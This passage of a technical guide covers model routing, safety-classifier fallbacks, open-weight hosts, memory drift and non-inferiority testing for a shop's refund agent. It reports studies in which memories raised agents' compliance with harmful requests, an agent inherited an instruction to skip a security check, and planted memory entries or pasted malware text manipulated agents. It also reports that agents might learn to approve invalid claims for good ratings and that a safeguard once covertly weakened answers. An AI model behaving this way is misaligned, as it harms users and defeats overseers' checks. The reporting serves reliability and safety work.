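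Routers rarely pick cases at random, though. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the usual model gets 890 of 900 simple cases and 80 of 100 hard ones right. The cheaper model gets 855 of the simple cases and 45 of the hard ones right, or 90% overall. If the router sends 100 cases to the cheaper model, the number of extra errors depends on which cases it sends.

| Cases that go to the cheaper model | Overall success rate | Mistakes per 1,000 |
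|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 30 |
| 100 simple cases | 96.6% | 34 |
| 100 random cases | 96.3% | 37 |
| The 100 hard cases | 93.5% | 65 |

Moving the hard cases to the cheaper model more than doubles the number of mistakes. Putting that model's 90% average into the formula would hide the increase, because the model succeeded on only 45% of the cases it received.

Which cases go to a different model depends on the reason for switching. Routing by difficulty sends easy questions to a cheap model, which does little harm unless the router misjudges a question. Routing by topic leaves most customers unaffected but can change nearly every answer on one subject. Routing by load switches models at busy times, so the refund agent might get worse during the rush of returns after Christmas. An outage can send every case to another model at once. A fallback after a refusal affects only the cases that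 the first model or its filters declined.

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the name covered several models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions and a reasoning model handled harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as which responses users preferred, so the share of questions sent to each model could change at any time.

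OpenAI ran its published GPT-5 evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it called the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience, so the scores did not measure this mixture.

GPT-5's router broke on launch day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He added that OpenAI was changing how the router chose between models, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Judgments of GPT-5 from that day were therefore based on a different mix of models from the one OpenAI had meant to release.

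Some answers may have come from more than one model. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, could not confirm this but said the router probably sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which could cause subtle contradictions.

OpenAI then began to route by topic as well. On September 2, 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently. By late September it was testing this routing on sensitive and emotional topics in general. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the system switched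 models for single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. A user who never asked could easily attribute a reasoning model's careful reply to the model they had chosen.

The mixture later depended on the user's plan and settings. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free and low-cost accounts to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By March 2026, automatic switching was optional for users on higher plans, according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). A manager's good experience on a paid account is therefore weak evidence of what a colleague will get on a free one.

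### Safety fallbacks in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with the classifiers that diverted some evaluators' prompts to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, and promised to inform users whenever one occurred.

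The average is little help to a company whose agent works in one of the affected fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. In the first, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 declined, and in the second, every refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.1% with Opus 4.8's answers and 74.9% without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.2% with them and 55.6% without. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers behind the higher GPQA Diamond score.

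On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, and 22.0% on the two groups combined. The gap between the groups doesn't measure how much the switch lowered the pass rate, because the classifiers selected a particular kind of task for the switch, and those tasks may have been harder for any model.

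Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice when the model changes, and a label on the response names the model that answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the substitute model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. If a refund agent had the same safeguards and fallback turned on, a dishonest customer might paste malware code into a complaint, hoping to get a weaker model.

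*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that one of Fable 5's safeguards was originally designed to weaken the model's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After AI researchers objected, the company apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Logging model names would not have exposed the weakened answers, because Fable 5 still wrote them.

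The share of requests that fall back has changed several times since then, though the model's name has stayed the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, after a US government directive, and later restored it with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). For an agent that answered health questions and lost 20% of its requests to a fallback model, a cut of that size would have reduced the share to 3%.

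The substitute model can change too. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch but to Opus 5 by August. With the current version, Fable 5.2, most Claude apps still send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives benchmark scores with the safeguards on unless otherwise noted, so they are a better guide to what customers receive.

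### When an agent changes models partway through a task

Developers who call Claude through the API have to turn fallback on in every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that features such as retry buttons and code that continues after a tool call often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. An agent could then fall back on one step of a task and refuse on the next. When several agents work together, only the one that received the refusal switches models, so a single model name isn't enough to describe the whole session.

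Switching models in the middle of a task also creates a combination that may be untested. If a classifier interrupts a response while it is streaming, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so two models can write one answer. The fallback model may also lack information that the first model had. According to Anthropic's documentation, it cannot read Fable 5.1's stored reasoning, so the API removes that reasoning. A model that takes over a refund after the order lookup would have to work out again the reasons the first model found for doubting the customer. Neither model's record on complete cases covers this, so the shop should count cases that changed models partway as a separate group in the formula.

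A change to the agent's tools can also cause refusals. One of Anthropic's classifiers declines requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its output, and the documentation lists a "reasoning" field in a tool's input as a common trigger. If the shop added such a field to its refund tool so that staff could check decisions, some requests that used to work might fail. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category of refusal and advises changing the prompt instead.

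Anthropic's fallback doesn't cover outages. If the requested model is overloaded or fails, the API returns an error, so only the deployer's own software can switch to another model. During the June suspension, an agent built on Fable 5 could keep working only if its deployer had another model ready. That model would then have handled every case, including the hardest.

OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the user. In its API and in Codex, some requests about cybersecurity or biology need extra safety checks that take time. OpenAI displays a message that offers a retry with a faster model and warns that this model may handle complex requests less well. If the agent runs unattended, the shop would have to decide in advance whether to wait for the checks or accept the faster model.

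### One open-weight model at many hosts

Even when the model's name is accurate, the company hosting it may change. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so dozens of companies may offer the same one, and a routing service can send each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared such hosts using data from AI Ping for the last three months of 2025. AI Ping is a routing service run by the researchers' employer, so they have an interest in finding that hosts differ. It listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. For popular models, most prices were within 5% of the official ones, but the service varied much more.

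Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while others did so for almost 5%. Li and colleagues did not publish their threshold for "slow". The difference between hosts matters more to an agent than to someone asking a single question, because an agent may call the model many times per task. If a refund takes ten model calls and slow responses occur independently, about 3% of refunds would include at least one slow response when the host is slow on 0.3% of requests, and about 40% when it is slow on 5%. The harness's time limits determine whether a slow response delays the customer or makes the case fail.

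Hosts also reported errors inconsistently. Some returned a success code even when the reply was empty or contained an error message. A harness that checks only the code could treat a failed request as a finished answer and close the customer's case. Input length limits also varied, so a long conversation that fits at one host may not fit at another.

Switching hosts can require changes to the harness, because hosts don't all accept requests in the same format. In tests of 18 hosts, the average model was available from 12.2 hosts in OpenAI's format but from only 3.6 in Anthropic's. An agent that uses Anthropic's format therefore has fewer backup hosts during an outage.

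Li and colleagues say a host's answers might differ under the same model name if the host quantizes the weights, fine-tunes them, adds safety filters, rewrites prompts, changes default settings or sends requests to a related model. They did not measure how often hosts did any of this, or whether the answers were equally accurate. Routing cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 38% compared with official prices and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average speed by about 90% compared with official access, but neither result shows that the cheaper or faster hosts were as accurate. In the same data, 77% of default routing settings prioritized performance, so a customer's requests could easily move to another host for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

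Tool calls need a separate test, because a host can return fluent text and still get a call's arguments wrong. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, publishes a verifier that compares other hosts' tool calls with those from its own service. The refund shop could send the same test cases to each host and check that every call uses a real tool, follows the required format, and contains the right order number and amount.

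### Keeping the record attributable

To keep its record usable, the shop needs to know which model took each action. Anthropic's API returns the name of the model that answered and a list of every attempt, including those a classifier stopped. The shop should save the full list, because nothing in the response's content marks the switch when a later turn goes straight to the substitute. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

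Test results need the same detail. Inspect, the evaluation software documented in UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, records both the requested model and the one that answered. By default, a task that ends in a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. Evaluators can make refusals raise an error instead, to distinguish them from failed attempts.

The model name in the response metadata doesn't show why a router chose that model, how a host has modified it, or whether a hidden safeguard has weakened its answer. For an open-weight model, the shop should also record the host and the time of each request. Audits that compare a host's outputs with those of a trusted copy can provide further evidence.

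The shop can also limit which models and hosts its agent uses. It can send every request to one host, though an outage would then stop the agent. It can leave fallback off and pass declined requests to staff. Or it can replace Anthropic's default routing with a list of up to three fallback models that it has tested and Anthropic permits. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If the shop saves the model's name with each refund, it can trace a double payment to the model that requested it.

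Testing the backup separately also lets the shop recalculate its expected success rate when the share of cases sent to the backup changes, without collecting a new record. Suppose the backup alone gets 90% of the shop's 1,000 cases right. The shop can then expect an overall rate of about 96.9% if 2% of cases go to the backup and 94.9% if 30% do. This works only if the cases sent to the backup resemble the full set. If they are mostly hard ones, the shop has to use the backup's success rate on hard cases, which was 45% in the earlier example.

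## Persistent memory and retrieval collections

A refund agent with persistent memory changes as it works, so this month's agent can differ from last month's even without a new release. Suppose it handled 1,000 cases, spread evenly over three months, and made 5 mistakes in the first month, 10 in the second and 15 in the third. The overall success rate of 97% doesn't show that the rate fell to 95.5% in the latest month. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large rise in mistakes.

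### How one case enters the next prompt

Suppose the agent refunds a customer for a lamp that arrived broken. When the case ends, a rule determines whether to store it. In many systems, a language model then shortens the case to a note, such as "Refund broken lamps without asking for a photo." When a similar request arrives, the harness searches memory for the closest notes and adds them to the prompt. The new decision can also go into memory and be retrieved for later requests.

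The note left out that the lamp cost $64 and that the customer had no earlier claims. When the model reads the note again, it may skip the photo for a customer with five earlier claims. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents tend to imitate what they retrieve. The more a new request resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

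### Four kinds of store

An agent can have several stores, and operators usually track them in different ways.

| Store | Example for the refund agent | Who changes it | Typical version control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation memory | A customer reported a broken lamp in May | The agent, during use | Varies; some products save each edit |
| Learned skills | A procedure for partly returned orders | The agent or its developers | Snapshots or tests, in some systems |
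| Instruction files | Rules for agents that work on the shop's code | Mostly developers | The same history as the code |
| Document collection and search index | The refund policy and product manuals | Staff and automatic imports | A version and date on each passage, if the operator stores them |

According to *ChronoMem* (2026), Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine records edits to individual memories and can restore an earlier revision. A learned skill is often a folder with instructions, helper scripts and a description of when to use them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes systems that keep a rewritten skill only if it passes a test. For document collections, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing a version and a timestamp with each passage so an auditor can tell which version the model read.

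Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are the easiest to track, because developers keep them with the code. Their measured effect on success is small. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from projects that already had such files. Success was 2.4% higher on average with the developers' files, but the difference could be due to chance. The agents followed the instructions, which led to more testing and exploration and raised costs.

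An instruction file can also change how an agent works without changing its results. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, though its success rate across all projects barely changed. The comparison covered only a few tasks, but a similar file could change how often a refund agent checked order histories, and its success rate might not show the change.

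### When the documents stay the same but the results change

Most document search relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. Suppose a customer asks about returning a used lamp. The old embedding model gives the shop's page on opened items a similarity of 0.71 and its warranty page 0.69. A new model gives them 0.66 and 0.72. If the agent reads only the top result, it now applies the warranty rules, although nobody has edited either page.

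Changing the embedding model can greatly change which documents an agent retrieves. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran 100 queries on the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models. On average, any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results for each query. This doesn't show which results were better, but after such a change the agent will base its decisions on a different set of results from the one behind its reliability record.

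Adding documents has a milder effect. When Wang, Tallent and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to a collection of 7,920, about 80% of the previous top 50 results stayed in the top 50. With one type of index, the share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the query. The results that stayed kept their relative order, so the new documents had only pushed others off the list.

Upgrading the embedding model also creates a transition period, because old and new vectors are incompatible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one upgrade in *When the Bill Falls* that raised the share of relevant documents found in the top ten from 83% to 88%. The safest method is to build a second index in the background and switch when it is complete, though building it can take days for hundreds of millions of documents. A shortcut is to keep the old index and translate new queries into the old format.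 For this upgrade, the best of five translation methods found only 64% as many relevant documents as the new model, while the old model found 95% as many. A team that took the shortcut could accurately record that it had installed a better embedding model, even though its search had become much worse.

A new ranking rule can change the results even when the vectors stay the same. *BRAG* (2026) tests a method that learns from feedback on earlier searches. By the fifth time someone asked a question, the method's top five results included 16 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant documents than plain search's did. With this method, search quality depends on how long the system has been in use.

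The shop can detect such changes by saving the results of 100 standard queries and rerunning the queries after every update to the index. Low overlap between the old and new results is a reason to rerun the refund cases, though it isn't itself a failure. An edit to the refund policy changes which decisions are correct, so the shop also has to regrade the old cases.

### What agents gain from experience

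Xiong and colleagues show how much depends on what an agent stores. They started three GPT-4o-mini agents with small memories and changed only the rule for adding new cases.

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital record queries | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
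| Cases that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Carefully selecting which memories to store more than doubled the agent's success rate on hospital records. The agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing, because it retrieved its own mistakes as examples and repeated them. Using a language model to make the selection worked well enough for hospital records but not for driving.

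The refund shop's staff check the agent's decisions, and this strict filter keeps mistakes out of the agent's memory. If the shop stops checking because the agent has a good record, mistakes could enter memory and make the agent worse.

Learned skills can reduce an agent's work and raise its success rate. In *SkillDroid* (2026), an agent turned completed tasks into procedures it could replay. Model calls per task fell from about 10 to about 3, and the success rate reached 91.1% in the last phase of the test. However, *SkillFlow* (2026) found that once an agent had stored an incorrect skill, it often repeated the mistake in later tasks. Most models could write new skills, but they differed more in whether they could recognize and repair bad ones.

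Accuracy can also fall as a library of good skills grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which accuracy was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Performance can also depend on how the harness delivers the skills. In *EconSkills* (2026), a web agent completed 28.1% of 360 tasks with no skills, 28.3% when the harness retrieved five skills for each task, and 11.4% when the harness loaded the whole library.

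### Drift over long use

Repeatedly rewriting an agent's memory can damage it even when every input is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 33 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it rewrite its notes after each batch. Its average success rate over ten runs was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten passes. After the tenth pass, it failed to solve 13 of the 33 puzzles in any run.

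The solutions were correct, so the rewriting must have caused the damage. In a related test on 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 kept its perfect score when it summarized all the solutions at once, but fell to about 53% by the tenth round when it updated its notes after each puzzle. Early mistakes in the notes affected later versions, and the model sometimes merged lessons from unrelated puzzles or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A refund agent could similarly shorten "Skip the photo for broken lamps under $50" to "Skip the photo for broken lamps."

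Newer models that controlled their own memory still got worse after an initial improvement.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude still performed better with its memory than without it, but a company that had tested any of these agents at its peak would have overestimated how well it worked later.

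Skills can drift in a similar way. *SKILL-KD* (2026) traces a rule for copying numbers from documents. The agent first changed the rule to keep units such as "mg", then to drop units that the question already mentioned, and then again to handle currency. Each edit responded to a real case. In another test, a spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for particular cells. For a refund agent, a rule about when to include the currency or the shipping cost could change the amount it pays.

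*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift by converting the current memory and a trusted reference into vectors and comparing them. This could identify a memory that needs review, but it is a weak test of reliability. Deleting "under $50" from a sentence barely changes its vector but could cost the shop a lot of money.

### Safety and unrelated decisions

Memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by a separate team (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested agents built on seven models. The agents accumulated memories from ordinary tasks, then received harmful requests. All seven complied more often with the memories than without them on each of three benchmarks. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

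To rule out the longer prompt as the cause, a control test replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In the version of the test where agents kept learning, GPT-4o complied with 51% of requests with its memories and 38% with the added instructions. The memories gave the agent many examples of completing tasks and none of refusing. Compliance did not return to its original level in longer runs. Adding memories of refusals reduced the problem but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

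*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a larger effect in a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time before the agent accumulated memories and 20.6% afterward. The study also warns that agents can learn shortcuts that earned good results in the past. If customers gave high ratings whenever the refund agent approved a claim, the agent could learn from its memories to approve invalid ones.

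True memories can also affect unrelated decisions. A refund agent, for example, should pay an impatient customer the same amount as a patient one. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored facts about users' personalities, such as impatience or concern about costs, and tested whether these changed the values that agents sent to tools in unrelated tasks. Across eight models, the rate of degraded values was 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers refined the scenarios over several rounds to expose the problem, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

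An attacker can also plant a false entry. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes how such entries return whenever the harness retrieves them, including during harmless tasks, and how some have no effect until a later session. An agent could therefore pass a test on the day of the attack and start making wrong payments weeks later.

### Why rollback is incomplete

Restoring an old prompt or harness brings back the old configuration only if the newer version left no stored data behind. Suppose the shop installs a new harness on Monday, and the agent misreads the policy and stores the note "Always refund shipping." On Tuesday the shop restores the old harness. The code is the same as on Sunday, but the agent retrieves Monday's note and overpays.

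*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, an October 2026 survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues, notes that restoring a self-modifying system's code does not automatically restore its other stored data. Memories, search indexes, skills and files can all preserve an update's influence. In one experiment the survey describes, a coding agent acquired an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept it even after further development on clean tasks.

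Deleting the original entry may not be enough either, because Monday's note could already be part of a customer summary, a skill and a cached plan. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore measures a rollback by how many of the known descendants, the items derived from the entry, it repairs, but any descendants that nobody has found will remain.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends preparing and testing the recovery procedure in advance. If a new version changes the memory format, the old code may not be able to read it, so the operator needs a snapshot or a way to convert the memory back. Restoring a database does not reverse payments, so they need a separate remedy.

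Restoring a snapshot can also erase information the agent needs. If the agent relied on its memory to know which customers it had refunded on Monday, restoring Sunday's snapshot could cause it to refund them again. The shop should record refunds in its order database and have ordinary code check that database before every refund.

After a rollback, the shop should test the agent's decisions as well as its recall, because an agent's recall of a stored fact is a poor guide to whether that fact will affect its other answers. In Zhao and Zhao's *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), agents named their predecessor in all 48 answers to a direct question but in only one of 48 open descriptions of themselves.

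### Freezing memory and the alternatives

The shop could prevent drift by freezing the agent's memory, but the agent would then stop learning. In Xiong and colleagues' driving test, the agent succeeded 40.5% of the time with a fixed memory, 50.9% when it added only correct cases, and 32.5% when it stored everything. A frozen memory is therefore the better choice if the shop can't reliably filter what the agent stores.

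Versioned memory states let the agent keep some of the benefit. The shop can let a copy of the agent learn for a month, freeze the copy's memory, test it and then release it like any other update. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) uses a similar design for research, freezing a skill library after the learning phase and testing it on new and original tasks. *MemSkill* (2026) saves a snapshot after each round of changes and returns to the best one if the latest does worse. Each snapshot can have its own reliability record. The shop could also freeze only part of the memory, letting the agent store facts about customers immediately but holding back general lessons, such as "Skip the photo", until the next release.

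An append-only log keeps every original case, so the shop can use it to rebuild a damaged memory. Original cases can also be more useful than summaries. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle tests, agents that could keep original cases were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize every time. But the log keeps growing, and it may contain personal data that the shop has to delete. A log alone also doesn't correct the agent, because the harness can keep retrieving a bad entry until someone excludes it from searches.

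Periodic retesting with live memory measures the agent as customers use it. Pu and colleagues recommend testing disposable copies so the test cases don't enter the real agent's memory. Running the same tests with memory turned off would show how much the memory helps or harms. The shop can't reuse its 1,000 recorded cases as they are, because the agent may have stored the answers to them. It needs either new cases or a copy of the memory without the old ones. It should schedule tests by the number of cases handled as well as by date, since in Zhao and colleagues' experiments safety fell sharply soon after the agents began to learn.

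The most ambitious option is a record that covers both the agent and its rule for what to store, summarize and delete. The claim would then be something like "An agent that starts with this memory and stores only cases approved by staff stays above 96% for its next 1,000 cases." The rule belongs in the record because the hospital agent, starting from the same memory, scored 13.0% under one rule and 38.9% under another.

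Evidence for such a claim is hard to gather because the shop's three months contain 1,000 decisions but only one history of the memory. Zhang and colleagues found that the same experiences can produce different memories depending on how the agent groups them and in what order. The shop could replay its cases in ten different orders, starting from the original memory each time, and test each resulting agent on new cases. If nine agents scored 97% and one scored 85%, the average would be 95.8%, but the shop would know that its update rule sometimes produces a bad agent.

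The record would also lapse if the shop changed the update rule or the model that writes the notes. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 built a good memory and the smaller GPT-5-nano then continued to update it. The memory became less useful to all three models that relied on it. For refunds, tested monthly snapshots are better because the shop can check a fixed memory before it affects any payments. A record that covers the update rule makes more sense for an agent that must learn daily and whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

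## Testing whether two configurations behave alike

Before the shop releases a new model, prompt or memory snapshot, it can run the old and new versions of its agent on test cases and compare the results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of cases, built from core workflows and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the search ranking changes. The new version's text can differ, but it must not add factual errors or refuse less reliably. To keep using its old 97% figure, the shop also has to decide how many cases to run and what result would be good enough.

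### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose each version attempts 100 cases, and the old one gets 97 right and the new one 93. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much well over 5% of the time, so an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference. But the results are also consistent with the new version being 9 points worse and making four times as many mistakes. Smaller tests are even less likely to detect a real difference, and with ten cases almost any new version would pass.

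Significance tests are still useful for detecting regressions. For example, *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a testing tool, agentrial, that runs an agent several times and uses Fisher's exact test to detect them. But if a small test finds no significant difference, that is little evidence that the two configurations behave alike.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The shop first sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept, say 2 points. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much, and accepts the version only if the results make that assumption implausible. In practice, the shop calculates the largest loss that fits the data at 95% confidence and checks whether it is below the margin.

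| Runs per version | Old | New | Largest loss that fits the data | Significant difference? | 2-point loss ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% | 93.0% | 9.0 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 2.4 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | 97.0% | 96.5% | 1.8 points | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 97.0% | 96.7% | 0.4 points | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary test treats the first three results alike, although only one of them supports keeping the record. It also flags the last result, where the loss is real but much smaller than the shop's limit. Failing the non-inferiority test doesn't prove the new version is worse. At 96.0%, the shop may just need more runs.

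The shop has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could see a possible loss of 2.4 points and then choose a margin of 2.5. *CoVeR* (2026) set a 2-point margin for a search agent before the full comparison with a version that used the whole budget. The agent passed at that margin, but at a stricter 1-point margin, the result on one dataset was inconclusive because the test was too small to detect such a loss.

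Choosing the margin takes judgment. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), which studies systems in which several models pass on their internal state, based its margin on the system's overall reported gain. It rejected separate margins for each task because the gains on single tasks were noisy and sometimes negative. The refund shop can base its margin on money. A 2-point loss means 20 more mistakes per 1,000 cases. If each mistake costs $40, the new version has to save at least $800 per 1,000 cases to be worth it.

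A non-inferiority test allows any improvement, so it suits a success rate. An equivalence test, which limits change in both directions, may suit other measures, such as the share of claims an agent approves. If that share was 80%, a rise to 90% and a fall to 70% are both reasons to investigate. But an equivalence test is wrong for a measure where one direction is simply better. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which studies whether a model can replace a human annotator, found that adding the upper limit cut a better model's pass rate from 98.4% to 3.0%.

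### How many runs the shop needs

For independent runs, the usual approximation for the number per version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (m − d)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, m is the margin and d is the true loss the shop expects. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of accepting a version whose loss equals the margin. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of accepting a version whose loss is only d.

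If both versions succeed 97% of the time, d is zero and each p(1 − p) is 0.0291. For a 2-point margin, n = 6.18 × 0.0582 / 0.0004, or about 900 runs per version. A 1-point margin needs about 3,600, because halving the margin quadruples the number. If the new version is truly half a point worse, the shop needs about 1,700 runs per version to have the same chance of passing with a 2-point margin.

Running 100 cases nine times each doesn't replace 900 different cases. If the agent always fails on the same cases, the eight extra runs of each add no information about other customers.

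Giving both versions the same cases can save a lot of work, because an unusually hard case then counts against both. What matters is f, the share of cases that flip between the versions. If the two success rates are equal, the shop needs

n = 6.18 × f / m²

cases. An agent with an independent 3% chance of failing on every case would have f = 5.8%, which gives 900 again, so pairing saves nothing. If the failures are mostly on the same cases and only 2% flip, about 310 cases are enough for a 2-point margin and 1,240 for a 1-point margin. With so few flips the formula is rough, and the shop should add some cases to be safe. It can estimate f from an earlier comparison, but a rerun of the old version alone would leave out any flips that the change causes.

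A team can run a paired test only if it saves a problem identifier with each result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcome of each problem in each condition but did not link outcomes across conditions, so it couldn't run a paired test on its 5,000 problems and had to call its claim of equivalence "suggestive". A paired test would have been better and required no more model calls.

Testing several kinds of case separately takes even more cases. Suppose the shop requires a new version to pass separately on broken goods, late parcels, gift cards, partial returns and discount codes, and runs enough cases in each group to give a version just as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing that group. That version then has only a 33% chance of passing all five. The shop can run more cases, or set strict margins only for the groups where mistakes are expensive.

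Sequential testing can reduce the average number of runs. The shop checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once the answer is clear, using stopping thresholds that account for the repeated checks. *AgentAssay* criticizes agentrial for lacking such a test.

### Rare, severe failures

A margin of 2 points is too wide for a failure that should almost never happen, such as paying a refund twice. For such a failure, the shop can count runs in a row without it. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n such runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. About 300 runs in a row without the failure therefore show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%.

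The upper limit after n clean runs is about 3/n, so the shop needs 3,000 clean runs to get below 0.1% and 30,000 to get below 0.01%. One double payment in 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the shop would need about 470 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back down to 1%.

Comparing two versions on a rare failure is even harder. If the old version pays twice in 0.1% of cases, ruling out a rise to 0.2% takes about 12,000 runs of each version. Few shops have that many cases, so a rule in ordinary code that blocks a second payment is a better safeguard. Runs also count only if they could have produced the failure, so 300 requests in which the payment service worked are no evidence of what the agent does when a confirmation gets lost.

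### Comparing outputs without scoring them

All these methods need someone to decide whether each case is correct. Other tests compare the outputs directly, mainly to check whether a hosting company is running the model it advertises. The power of such a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether outputs from two versions resemble each other as much as outputs from the same version do. It adds the average similarity within the old outputs to the average similarity within the new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose an agent answers only "yes" or "no", and two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the old version answers "yes" 90% of the time and the new one 60%, the result is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

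For longer text, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared two sets of answers using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with the similarity of two answers based on the number of positions at which they had the same token. To find out whether an MMD score could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled answers between the two sets and recalculated it. MMD doesn't need the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can save answers to fixed prompts now and compare them with new answers next month.

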